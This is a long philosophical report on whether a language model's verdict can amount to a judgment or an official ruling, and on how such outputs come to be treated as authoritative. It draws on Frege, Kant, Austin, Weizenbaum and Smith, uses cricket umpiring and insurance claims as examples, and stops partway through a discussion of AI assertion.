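# Whether a language model's answer can be a judgment, and how deployed systems come to be treated as authorities

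## What do "judgment", "decision" and "authority" mean?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question or a file, it produces a reply piece by piece. People now ask such programs for rulings as well as information, such as whether an insurance claim qualifies, whether a post breaks a website's rules, or who is at fault in a quarrel. The reply can read just like a letter from an official who has weighed the case. People disagree about whether the program has judged anything, and about whether, and when, anyone should treat its words as settling the matter. Both disputes depend on what "judgment", "decision" and "authority" mean, and each word covers several things that usually occur together.

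A cricket match can show how judgment, decision and authority differ. Suppose a ball strikes a batter on the leg and three voices shout "Out!". One is the umpire's, one is that of a spectator with a good view, and the third is a recording of the same umpire from the week before, played over a loudspeaker. Only the umpire's call ends the batter's innings (the batter's turn to bat). Under Marylebone Cricket Club's *The Laws of Cricket* (2026), an umpire may give a batter out only after a fielder appeals, and the official signal is a raised index finger, which the shout merely accompanies. The umpire can correct a call promptly, but after that it is final, even if it is wrong. A batter who is out may also walk off without waiting for the umpire, but if a batter who is not out leaves because of the recording, the umpires have to call the ball dead and bring the batter back.

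### Four things called judgment

Sometimes "judgment" means a mental commitment, as when a cricket umpire watches the ball and makes up her mind that it would have hit the wicket. A spectator can make the same judgment. The umpire can also make it silently. If no fielder appeals, she must not give the batter out, however sure she is.

"Judgment" can also mean a skill. An umpire with good judgment is good at applying the rules of dismissal to one delivery after another. The umpire keeps this skill between matches, and a single bad call does not show that the umpire lacks it.

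The raised finger is different again, because it is a public act. A bribed umpire can raise his finger without having made up his mind about the ball. J. L. Austin, the founder of speech-act theory, put such pronouncements in their own class, "verdictives" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Assertion*, 2007).

The batter cares about the decision together with its consequences, which are that the innings is over and the scorers record it. An umpire who raises a finger at a practice session to help a young player learn the rules performs the same public act, but it doesn't end anyone's innings.

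The loudspeaker supplies none of the four, though it does reflect a judgment the umpire made last week about a different ball.

In this report, a verdict is the words in which a person or system states a result, such as "Out", "Yes" or "refused". To make a judgment is to assess a case against a standard and commit to the result, so that others can ask the judge for reasons and hold the judge to them. The silent umpire makes a judgment but delivers no verdict. A decision is a judgment, or an act that takes the place of one, that settles what will happen and changes someone's position. The bribed umpire therefore delivers a verdict and makes a decision without making a judgment.

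### Grasping, judging, asserting

In notes he left unpublished, excerpted in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished three steps in making a statement. A person first grasps a thought, for instance that the ball would have hit the wicket. A person can do this without taking the thought to be true or false, as when asking whether the ball would have hit. The person then judges, which for Frege means inwardly recognizing that the thought is true. Finally, the person asserts the thought by communicating that recognition. Frege returned to these acts in his 1918 essay "Der Gedanke" ("The Thought"), in a passage that Künne (2013) discusses at length in *Merely entertaining a thought, judging and asserting*.

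A conditional shows the gap between the first step and the other two. Someone who says "if he is out, the match is over" uses the words "he is out" without claiming that he is. In *Assertion*, Geach (1965) credited Frege with the general observation by naming it after him. It holds that the same proposition can be asserted in one place and left unasserted in another.

No form of words can therefore guarantee that a judgment lies behind it. Frege noticed that "it is true that 2 is prime" adds nothing to "2 is prime". A sentence is an assertion because of the force with which a speaker puts it forward, and an actor on a stage can use the most emphatic wording without that force. Similarly, when a program prints "after careful consideration I have concluded that", the phrase does not help settle whether anything was considered.

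Frege defined judgment as recognizing a truth, which seems to rule out mistaken judgments. Mark Textor reads Frege this way, and on his reading an umpire who wrongly gives a batter out has only tried to judge. Van der Schaar (2018) disagrees in *Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent*, partly because Frege called reasoning from false premises "pseudo-inference" but had no matching term for judging a falsehood to be true. Allowing mistaken judgments also fits ordinary usage, and it is more convenient because otherwise every wrong answer from a machine would show that it had not judged, and every wrong call would show the same about an umpire.

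Van der Schaar's second distinction, between an empirical and a logical notion of judgment, matters more for machines. In the empirical sense, "John judges that snow is white" reports an event in the world, which a psychologist could study from outside. Judging in the logical sense is the act from the first-person point of view of whoever performs it. Experiments on people or programs study judging in the empirical sense. They can find a state that varies with the evidence and drives the answer, but the measurement alone may not settle whether that state amounts to someone's holding a thing true.

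Frege wrote that the movements of atoms in his own brain are neither true nor false, any more than an eddy in a river is. If describing a language model as arithmetic on a chip were enough to show that it cannot judge, describing Frege's brain as moving atoms would show that he could not judge either. An argument that models cannot judge therefore has to point to some difference between what happens on the chip and what happens in the brain.

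### Why rules run out

Immanuel Kant was interested in judgment as a skill. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he defined the power of judgment as the capacity to tell "whether something falls under a given rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*). He also argued that rules cannot fully govern how this capacity is used.

Cricket's leg-before-wicket rule illustrates the argument. One of its conditions is that the ball would have hit the wicket if the batter's body had not been in the way. To help umpires tell whether it would have, Marylebone Cricket Club supplies a second rule, which is to assume that the ball would have continued on the path it was following before it struck the batter. The umpire then has to tell what path the ball was following. A third rule could be to extend the line from the bounce to the leg, but she would then have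 to tell where the ball bounced.

To apply a rule R to a case c, someone must settle whether c falls under R. If only a rule could settle that, a second rule, R1, would have to state that anything with feature F falls under R. Someone would then have to settle whether c has feature F, which would require a third rule, R2, and so on without end. Since people do apply rules, at some step a person must see that the case fits without consulting a further rule. Kant concluded that judgment is a talent that people can practice but that nobody can teach as a doctrine.

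The regress argument correctly shows that something other than a rule has to connect a rule to a case. But detailed rules still narrow the room for disagreement, and the argument doesn't show that only a human being can end the regress. A thermostat ends it by responding to the temperature without consulting a rule about how to apply its setting. The argument leaves open what has to connect the rule to the case for the result to count as judgment.

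### Kinds of authority

"Authority" also has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authorities, whose judgments are reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. Theoretical authority is also commonly called epistemic authority. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis instead of weighing the symptoms herself treats the doctor as a theoretical authority. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour has practical authority. A driver may be right that 60 would be safe on that stretch and still have a duty to keep to 55. Most theorists hold that the reason to comply comes from who issued the directive and does not depend on its content.

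The umpire's authority is practical, and it goes with a position. Each of the two umpires on the field answers appeals only on matters within his or her own jurisdiction. An umpire who is in doubt when the other had the better view must consult that colleague on the point of fact and then give the decision. The colleague is briefly an epistemic authority, but the first umpire keeps the practical authority. An official who consults a language model before signing a letter is, at least on paper, in the same situation as the first umpire.

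A separate distinction is between de facto authority, which people in fact obey or believe, and legitimate authority, which they ought to obey or believe. A stranger in a reflective jacket who waves cars away from an open road has de facto authority for as long as the drivers take him for an official. A police officer who does the same at the scene of a crash, with the legal power to do it, has legitimate authority. A popular health adviser whose followers accept whatever he tells them is a de facto epistemic authority, whether or not his advice is any good. The encyclopedia entry describes de facto political authority as resting on belief, because subjects obey a state largely because many of them think it has the right to rule. Many writers outside political philosophy follow the sociologist Max Weber in using "legitimate" for any authority that its subjects accept, so a survey showing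 that people regard an automated ruling as legitimate is evidence only of de facto authority.

Deference is adopting another's verdict instead of forming one's own. It is often sensible, and Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski have given well-known accounts of when it is justified.

### How a language model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

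p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. The software then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. Drawing at random is called sampling, and it is one reason the same question can get different answers.

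The scores depend on billions of numerical weights, which developers set by training. In the first stage, they adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text, most of which people wrote. Much of that text records human judgments, in court opinions, reviews and arguments between strangers. To that extent a model resembles the loudspeaker, but its probabilities change with the case it is given, while the recording is the same for every ball. In later stages, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. Some developers also write principles and have a model grade answers against them. Many current models produce a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer. The user may see it in full, in summary or not at all.

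A user rarely controls the whole input. The company that deploys the model usually places its own instructions ahead of the user's question, and these can fix the form of the reply. Suppose an insurer's instructions end with "Answer only Yes or No: does this claim qualify?" A model that its developers have trained to follow instructions will nearly always comply. To make certain of it, the insurer's software can discard every token except those two and rescale:

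P(Yes) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

Suppose a claim form lacks the date of the accident. With no restriction on its output, the model might put 97% of its probability on tokens that begin a reply such as "The form does not give the date", 1.8% on "Yes" and 1.2% on "No". Restricting the output to "Yes" or "No" rescales the last two to 60% and 40%. If the software picks the more probable token, the claimant receives the same "Yes" as if the model had put 99% on that answer before rescaling. Even an untrained network with random weights would return "Yes" or "No", whatever the claim contained, because the software allows no other output.

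The model may still have weighed the facts in the file, since the balance between "Yes" and "No" in a trained model may well depend on them in sensible ways. The verdict alone is not evidence either way. Umpires must also give one of two answers, so a forced choice does not by itself disqualify the one who makes it. But cricket has a rule that if doubt remains after the umpires have consulted, the decision is "Not out". The insurer could add a similar line to its instructions, and experiments could then test whether the model's answers follow anything that deserves to be called doubt.

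### Two questions

The first question is whether a language model that produces a verdict also makes a judgment, or does something close enough to it. The second is how people and institutions come to treat such verdicts as authoritative, and when they should.

Whether a model can judge and whether it has authority are separate questions, because judgment and authority can occur apart. The coin toss before a cricket match binds both captains, although the coin makes no judgment. A spectator may consider a decision more carefully than the umpire does and still have no authority. If philosophers agreed that models judge, that would not give any model an official position. Even if they agreed that models don't judge, an agency could still give model outputs legal effect, and a patient could still have good reason to believe a model about a rash, as she has good reason to believe a thermometer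 about a fever. Widespread obedience to a system also doesn't show what goes on inside it.

The questions of judgment and authority meet only when a position carries a duty to consider each case. A claimant whose file nobody considered then has a complaint even if the refusal was correct, so whether the model judged bears directly on whether its verdict can stand in for the official's. But this is one premise among several, since even a good judge has no authority to decide a case without being appointed.

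## What would a language model need in order to judge?

Anyone who denies that a language model can judge has to name something that people have and the model lacks. Pointing out that the model only does arithmetic is not enough, because human brains are only atoms and people can still judge. Critics of artificial intelligence have named several candidates over the past fifty years, and many of them sound as much like descriptions of wisdom as of judgment. A useful test for each is whether a person without it would be unable to judge or would only judge badly.

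### Weizenbaum on judgment and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became known in the 1960s for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords and applied a stored rule to turn it into a reply. Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that a sentence containing "everybody" could draw the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program.

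Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976) contains two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is about the word "judgment". Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum says "judgment" is not the proper word for a decision reached by applying logic only, because such a decision is a determined calculation with one possible outcome. Berry thinks the same is true of ChatGPT.

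The argument depends on two doubtful premises, that a judgment is never a calculation with one possible outcome and that computers perform only such calculations. If having a single outcome were all that kept a calculation from being a judgment, drawing tokens at random would make it one, but nobody thinks that adding randomness does that. A judgment can also have only one possible answer. An umpire who sees the ball bounce well wide of the stumps on the leg side can only reject a leg-before-wicket appeal, but she has still judged where the ball bounced.

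In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor replied to the premise that computers only calculate. He pointed out that a computer is on one level just a physical system, and that people find even simple arithmetic in it only by interpreting its states as symbols. Someone who is willing to interpret voltages as sums needs a further reason to refuse to interpret some of the sums as weighing evidence.

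Weizenbaum's other argument is about what people ought to do, and it does not depend on any limit to machine intelligence. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), which answers a hostile review by one of the founders of the field, he repeated that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could attain. He argued that a computer learns from its own experience of the world, which has to differ from a human upbringing, so its intelligence will always be alien to some range of human affairs. He held that decisions in that range should rest on grounds that human beings can accept, so people ought not to hand them to computers. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and might get some of them right. But the preface, which *Computers and People* (1976) reprinted, describes these as tasks computers ought not to do, whether or not anyone can make them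 do it.

Weizenbaum's exchange with McCarthy over psychotherapy shows that he objected mainly to using computers for such work, however well they might judge. McCarthy could see no objection to a computer therapist that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that a patient in a machine's care would come to regard himself as a mere object.

Moor thought that the argument from alienness confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may know less about a village than its residents and still be the best person to treat their infections. He also noticed that "grounds" could mean either the computer's internal workings or the justifications it offers. A long record of winners shows that someone can pick racehorses, even if he cannot explain how. There is no such record for a professor's grades, so people look at the justifications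 instead, and Moor proposed treating computers the same way. His example was MYCIN, a medical program with over 200 rules for choosing antibiotics, which could explain how it had reached a conclusion. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

Moor's reply is a good answer to the claim that a machine's grounds must always be unacceptable, but it applies poorly to language models. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules that produced its conclusions. A language model generates its justification the same way it generates its verdict, one token at a time, and nothing guarantees that the justification describes how the model reached the verdict. Excellent reasons from a language model are therefore weaker evidence of competence than the same reasons from MYCIN would have been.

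Weizenbaum thought that people sometimes fail to judge, too. He drew on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote that government policymakers "did not judge; they calculated". If officials can make decisions without judging, then the difference between judgment and calculation is not simply the difference between people and machines.

### Smith on reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, drew a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he called what computers do "reckoning". In a talk titled *Reckoning and Judgment*, he described reckoning as the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". A reckoning system manipulates representations that people can interpret as being about the world,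 but the system does not understand what they are about.

His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To judge that something is so is to take the world to be that way. Having a representation that someone else can read as a claim about the world is not enough.
2. A system can take the world to be some way only if it registers objects as objects, which includes telling an object apart from a description of it.
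3. The system must also hold its representations to the world, so that when the two disagree, the world wins. Smith called this deferring to the world.
4. A system does this only if the difference between right and wrong matters to it.
5. Nothing matters to present computers, so they reckon and do not judge.

Smith used "registering" to mean finding the world intelligible as made up of things with properties. He thought the world does not come already divided into such things. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) reports Smith's example of a group of islands. The number of islands depends on whether a rock that barely breaks the surface counts as one, and a closer look turns up more such rocks. Someone who says "there are twelve" has already decided what counts as an island. Early AI researchers gave their programs ready-made objects, and Smith thought this skipped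 the hardest part.

To explain the gap between an object and its description, Smith imagined a user who tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in a certain slot. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for his own, and the computer copies the file to that one. Smith's objection is that the computer has no means of understanding the two situations as different, not that it was fooled, since a person could fall for the same trick. The computer deals only with "whatever is in the slot" and never with a particular stick.

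For Smith, a judge with something at stake cares about getting the answer right but is dispassionate about who wins. Mitchell (2026), a computer scientist and friend of Smith's, quotes his view of computers in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*: "They don't give a damn." She thinks this is still true of language models. In her view, they can talk about their beliefs and desires but have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake.

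### Judgment or good judgment?

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company decides whether claims qualify, using the company's categories without ever wondering whether they fit. He may well decide badly, but he still judges claims. Registering the world freshly and in detail is therefore a requirement for judging well, not for judging at all. Even the clerk's kind of judging seems to require a weaker ability, which is to grasp that the form could misdescribe the accident. If he could not grasp this, it would be hard to see his verdict as a verdict about the accident.

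Experiments can partly test whether a language model grasps this difference. A model told in a later message that someone forged the form should stop relying on the form's contents but still treat the accident as an open question. If it did this reliably and in unfamiliar cases, it would have what Smith's computer lacked when the trickster swapped the sticks. Smith could still object that the model has only moved from one text to another. Since the clerk may also see only texts, the objection must be that the clerk's texts connect to the world in some way that the model's do not.

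The same distinction applies to holding oneself to the world. Any judgment requires being open to correction in principle, but only good judgment requires welcoming it. An umpire who ignores the evidence after making up her mind has still judged, though badly. But if nothing could count for her as a mistake, it would hardly make sense to say she had taken something to be true.

It is harder to say whether a judge must have something at stake. A bored umpire in a meaningless match still judges, so judging doesn't require strong feeling. Someone who ticks boxes at random to finish a survey doesn't judge, because he has no concern for whether the answers are right. This supports Smith up to a point, since a judge apparently has to aim at the correct answer. It does not show that the aim must be felt, or that it must come from having a life that can go well or badly. A functionalist would say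 that a system aims at correctness if it looks for errors and changes its answer when it finds them, while Smith would say that it only behaves as if errors mattered to it.

The ethical part of Smith's definition clearly concerns good judgment. He said he meant what is missing when we say that someone "lacks judgment", and he compared it to *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. Mitchell also quotes him calling judgment the standard to which human thinking should aspire. People who fall short of that standard still judge constantly, so a model that fell short of it might still judge in the ordinary sense.

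Smith's conditions come from a philosophical tradition with a mixed record on computers. Krishnan (2020) traces them to Martin Heidegger by way of Hubert Dreyfus and John Haugeland. In 1972 Dreyfus concluded that further significant progress in AI was extremely unlikely, because people grasp situations as wholes in ways that nobody could program. Moor replied that what looks lawless at one level may follow laws at another, and that activity people are not aware of might still be computable. Progress since then has supported Moor. Smith's argument is safer because he expected AI to change the world and denied only that its feats amounted to judgment, but this also means that no feat could easily refute him. Keer found it hard to tell when Smith was describing a specific mechanism and when he was leaving room for a future theory. Without a mechanism, it's hard to say what evidence would show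 that something matters to a machine.

### Does completing a pattern exclude evaluating?

Smith wrote before chatbots based on large language models were widely used, but Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) address these models specifically in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that training fits a model's token probabilities to how people use language but does not tie them to truth. To evaluate a claim, they say, a system would need an internal way to test the claim and withdraw it. They conclude that a model completes patterns and never evaluates claims, even when its answers are accurate, and that making it larger would not change this.

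They describe text generation as a walk on a graph. The points are tokens, an answer is a path through them, and each link has a probability P(w | c), where w is the next token and c is the text so far. In this description, an answer's apparent conclusion is only the point where the path stops.

The description is accurate, but it does not support the conclusion, because whether a system checks a statement depends on how it computes P(w | c). A program could receive the text "17 × 24 = 408, true or false?", multiply the numbers, and assign probability 1 to "true" if the product matches the stated answer and to "false" if it does not. This program also draws a token from P(w | c), so its output is also a walk on a graph, but it has checked the arithmetic.

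A language model has to compute P, because there are far too many possible texts to store a probability for each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 tokens. The model must therefore compute probabilities even for texts that nobody has written before, and whether any of that computation counts as evaluation is a question for experiments on the inside of models. Developers also train models on problems whose answers software can check, for example by running code against its tests. This training rewards correct answers over merely plausible ones, so the claim that nothing ties the procedure to truth is too strong for training in general.

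Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the resulting condition "epistemia", which they define as one "in which linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". A user feels they know something without having done any of the work of evaluating it. The researchers describe this as a feature of how the systems are built and used, "not a psychological quirk". Yet in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), Quattrociocchi calls it a flaw in how people interpret the models. The two versions need different evidence, because users might skip evaluation even if the model had done it well, just as a patient may accept a sound diagnosis without understanding it. Evidence that users have stopped evaluating answers would therefore not show that the model doesn't evaluate them.

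### The seven contrasts

Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgment into seven stages and pair each with a stage of machine processing. They call the gap within each pair a fault line. The seven fault lines have quite different bases, although Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat them all as structural.

Parsing is the contrast between people and models that rests most plainly on architecture. People take in a scene already organized into agents, objects and intentions, while a model's software cuts text into tokens by a fixed procedure. That procedure can cut in bad places, such as splitting "therapist" into "the rapist" or mishandling a prefix that signals negation. But the network's many layers process the text after it is cut. Light-sensitive cells in the eye don't recognize intentions either, so the fair comparison is between human perception and the whole system's processing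 of the text.

Grounding also depends on architecture, but more on what developers connect the model to. A text-only model lacks the sight, sound and company that people begin with. Some models now accept images and audio, although Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard this access as derivative. They give the example of a transcript containing the words "say that again and see what happens", which a model might not recognize as a threat, and argue that people would hear the threat in the speaker's voice. But a person who had only the transcript wouldn't hear the voice either, and courts and insurers often decide cases from documents. Lack of perception makes some judgments harder and may rule out those that require having witnessed the events, but it doesn't rule out judging a case from its file.

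The contrast in experience combines two claims. The first is that a model has no lived past, which follows from its design, because its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Engineers can add a store of notes, but that doesn't give the model a remembered life. The second is that models don't grasp physical objects or people's beliefs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite tests that models failed, but these are evidence about how particular models behave, which later training can change.

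Causal reasoning is almost entirely a matter of behavior. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, people reason with models of cause and effect, while language models rely on correlations. Their evidence is that language models perform worse when asked about unfamiliar or hypothetical causes. That is a fair test, but if a future model passed it, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would have to give up the claim or find another reason for it.

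Whether a language model has motivation depends mainly on what training does to it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that training on human preferences changes a model's tendencies without giving it goals of its own. They cite a model trained this way that rejected harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted torturing one for the same purpose. This is good evidence that the model's stated values were not coherent, but weaker evidence that nothing shaped from outside can have goals, because they also trace many human motives to evolution, which nobody chose.

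The contrast in metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, would matter most for judgment if it held up. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write, "Humans can refrain from judging; LLMs must predict". A model must produce a token, but that token can begin a refusal to answer, unless something outside the model, such as the insurer's software, allows only "Yes" or "No". They also say that a model's "I'm not sure" is a phrase with no signal of confidence behind it. Researchers can investigate this claim about the inside of the model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues recommend testing when a system expresses uncertainty, asks for missing information or declines to answer, which would have little point if the outcome were fixed in advance.

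Finally, they say that human judgments express values and have stakes, while a model suffers nothing when it is wrong and can defend itself only by producing more text. People also use words to defend their judgments, but they can lose a job or a friend over them. No benchmark score would remove this contrast, which rests partly on what a model is and partly on how institutions assign responsibility.

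Only parsing, part of grounding and part of experience therefore depend on architecture, and none of these seems necessary for judging a written case. Loru and co-authors compared how people and models rate news outlets. Their experiment is relevant to the behavioral contrasts, but it could not show that those contrasts are permanent.

### Functionalist replies

Functionalists about the mind hold that a state is a belief or a judgment because of what it does. Roughly, someone judges that an insurance policy has lapsed if she is in a state that evidence of a missed payment tends to produce, that leads her to refuse the claim and write a suitable letter, and that goes away when she finds the receipt for the payment. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the state is in a brain or on a chip.

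Moor applied this kind of thinking to decisions. In the narrow sense, deciding is just selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card during a trick. In the broad sense it includes finding the options and evaluating them. Moor argued that computers already did the latter, and his example was Arthur Samuel's program for playing checkers. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a formula of this general kind:

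V = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wn·fn

Each f measured some feature of the position, and each weight w set how much that feature counted. The program adjusted the weights by playing many games, sometimes against itself, until it beat a champion. Moor did not see the use of a formula as an objection, since a slow and patient person could choose moves the same way.

Samuel's program shows that a computer can evaluate options. But it had a fixed goal and a clear record of wins and losses, and few rulings are like that, so the example leaves open whether a language model evaluates options when it writes "refused".

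Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a related but more permissive view. Taking this stance means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. For example, a person playing chess against a computer can anticipate its moves better by assuming that it will try to save its queen. Dennett held that if the strategy works reliably across a wide range of behavior, there is no further fact about whether the thing really has beliefs.

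Language models are hard for this view to handle because they can play parts. If a user tells a model to write as a claimant's lawyer, the best prediction is that the text will argue for the claim. If the next user asks for the insurer's lawyer, the same model will argue against it. The stance works both times, but it predicts what the character will say. Similarly, an actor playing an umpire is predictable as an umpire only during the play. To attribute a judgment to the model, one would want something that stays the same when the part changes.

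In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than Dennett's view requires and argue that advanced language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They start from the everyday observation that models answer questions, then reason that answering a question involves knowing things and that knowing involves believing. They also reject the inference from "it is just predicting tokens" to "it does not think", for much the same reason that Moor rejected "it is only a calculator". The weak point is their starting observation. Geach and Frege showed that words can appear without anyone asserting them, so a critic such as Mitchell can accept that models produce answers but deny that they answer in the sense that involves knowledge.

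The remaining reply applies the critics' standard to people. Much human judgment is fast and unconscious. Moor mentions drivers who make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. People also give reasons afterwards that can't have been the real ones. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them. If judging required deliberating first and then reporting the deliberation accurately, people would judge far less often than they think they do.

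This reply defeats two common objections, that a model answers too quickly to have judged and that it makes up its reasons later. It does not show that a model judges, because two systems can share a defect without sharing anything else. People and models also differ in what happens after they give a reason. An umpire may call "not out" in an instant and explain only at the tea interval that the ball bounced outside leg stump. Even if she made up the explanation, it binds her future calls, and players will complain if she ignores it an hour later.

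### Four conditions

These arguments leave four conditions for judgment, once the parts about wisdom or a human upbringing are set aside. A judge needs to be sensitive to reasons, to stay committed to the result over time, to have something at stake in being right, and to be answerable for what she concludes.

A model can repeat an answer without being committed to it. Suppose an insurer's model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%, and the software picks between them at random with those probabilities. Of 1,000 claimants with identical forms, about 600 would get "Yes" and 400 "No", and it would be odd to say that the model was committed to either. The insurer could make all 1,000 answers "Yes", without changing the model, by having the software always pick the more likely token. It would be better evidence of commitment if the model's verdict agreed with its answers to related questions,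 such as what the insurer owes and how to treat the next claim.

The strong form of answerability is responsibility for a result, and the weak form is the ability to meet a challenge by defending the result or giving it up. Weizenbaum worried in 1972 that no human being would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says", which would leave nobody to challenge. Moor agreed that computers are not legally or morally responsible for their decisions, and added that one cannot sue a computer. But young children judge that it is raining without being liable for anything, so judgment can't require legal responsibility. Legal responsibility matters for decisions and for the people who hold positions, while judgment itself seems to require the weak form of answerability.

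| Condition | What experiments can test | What remains conceptual |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to reasons | Whether the verdict changes with the relevant facts and stays the same when only the wording changes | Whether responding to text about the facts is responding to the facts |
| Commitment over time | Whether a stated reason governs later answers and similar cases | Whether the judge is the model, the conversation or the character it is playing |
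| Stakes | Whether the system looks for its own errors and holds back when the evidence is poor | Whether being right can matter to something that may feel nothing |
| Answerability | Whether it gives way to good objections and resists mere pressure | Whether replying to a challenge is enough, or a judge must also bear the consequences |

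## Can a model's sentence perform the act of ruling?

Commitment and answerability are conditions on the speaker. A ruling also depends on what the sentence does, which can be independent of what the speaker is thinking. A judge who has privately decided to dismiss an appeal has not dismissed it until she announces the dismissal in court, and the announcement ends the appeal even if she is thinking about something else.

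J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) gives the classic account of how people act by speaking. Austin noticed that someone who says "I promise" is making a promise, not describing one. He distinguished three things that a speaker does at once. The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as warning, promising or ruling. The perlocutionary act is affecting the hearers, such as by frightening or convincing them. A forger who sends a fake dismissal letter may convince an appellant to give up, but the letter does not dismiss the appeal.

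### Verdictives and exercitives

Austin's verdictives are acts of delivering a finding based on evidence or reasons, as when a jury convicts or a doctor gives a diagnosis. He called acts that exercise a power, a right or influence "exercitives", such as appointing, ordering and sentencing. Someone performing an exercitive decides that something is to be so, rather than judging that it is so. A diagnosis is a judgment of what is so and can therefore be incorrect. A minister's choice of ambassador can be foolish or illegal but not incorrect, because there was no fact about who the ambassador was until the minister chose one.

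An official finding often has consequences because an official made it. An umpire's call of "Out" puts the batter out because of the umpire's position, but Austin added that the call is still right or wrong on the evidence.

"Your appeal is dismissed" normally conveys a finding that the grounds of appeal fail and also ends the proceedings. A law professor who reads the file and announces that the appeal fails conveys the same finding but doesn't end the proceedings. A court that dismisses an appeal because the appellant never paid the fee ends the proceedings without making any finding on the grounds.

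### How a ruling fails

Austin thought that an act like this requires an accepted procedure, the right people and circumstances for it, and participants who carry it out correctly and completely. If any of these is missing, the act does not take place, which Austin called a misfire. In one of his examples, a man whom nobody has appointed to name a ship smashes a bottle on the hull and proclaims a name, but the ship remains unnamed.

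Insincerity is a different kind of failure, which Austin called an abuse. Someone who promises with no intention of keeping the promise has still promised. A bribed judge who never weighed the grounds has still dismissed the appeal, although another court may later set her order aside. (Courts also let some orders stand until someone challenges them even though the judge lacked the power to make them, so the law is less tidy than Austin's scheme.)

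On Austin's scheme, a ruling requires standing but not inner judgment. A language model's lack of inner judgment would therefore not be enough to show that its output cannot dismiss an appeal. A critic can answer that Austin was thinking of people who are capable of sincerity but happen to be insincere, and that something that could never be sincere might not be performing acts at all.

### One sentence from four sources

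A judge who has heard an appeal dismisses it by announcing in court, "Your appeal is dismissed." She does not dismiss it by practicing the same words the night before. Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, explains this kind of effect using the example of a judge who sentences a defendant to life in prison. Her words constitute the sentencing because, in saying them, she follows the rules that define sentencing.

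A court clerk may have the same sentence in a template, with a blank for the name. Until the clerk sends it, the sentence has no force, just as "he is out" has none in "if he is out, the match is over". If a judge has already ruled, the clerk who sends it is informing the appellant of the dismissal on the court's behalf. If the court's rules allow the clerk to reject late appeals, her letter may itself be the dismissal, and she is exercising that power herself. If she picks the wrong template before anyone has ruled, the letter misfires, although the appellant may miss a deadline because he believed it.

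An actor who speaks a line dismissing an appeal in a courtroom drama does not actually dismiss one, and neither does the playwright. Austin set stage speech aside as a use of language that depends on ordinary use. A real judge acting in the play would not dismiss an appeal either. She has the standing to do so, but nobody in the theater takes her to be using it.

Whether a language model's sentence counts as a ruling depends nearly entirely on the setting. A student who asks for a sample dismissal letter gets something like the clerk's template. An appellant who pastes in his file and asks how the court will rule may receive the same four words, but they are at most a prediction. A tribunal might also connect a model to its case system, under a rule that any output with those words goes out under the tribunal's seal and closes the file. If the tribunal has the power to make such a rule, it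 dismisses the appeal when the model produces those words. It is much less clear whether the model has performed any act.

### Can a model assert anything?

Most of the philosophical debate on this question is about assertion, a simpler act than ruling. That debate bears on the verdictive half of a dismissal, because finding that the grounds fail is at least partly asserting that they fail.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, deny that current models assert. They think an asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function, which roughly means that the outputs are supposed to represent how things are. A model that has gone through only the first stage of training doesn't meet this requirement, but further training for correctness may give its outputs that function. Butlin and Viebahn also require that the people who deal with an asserter be able to sanction it, and they argue that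 even models trained for correctness don't meet this second requirement.

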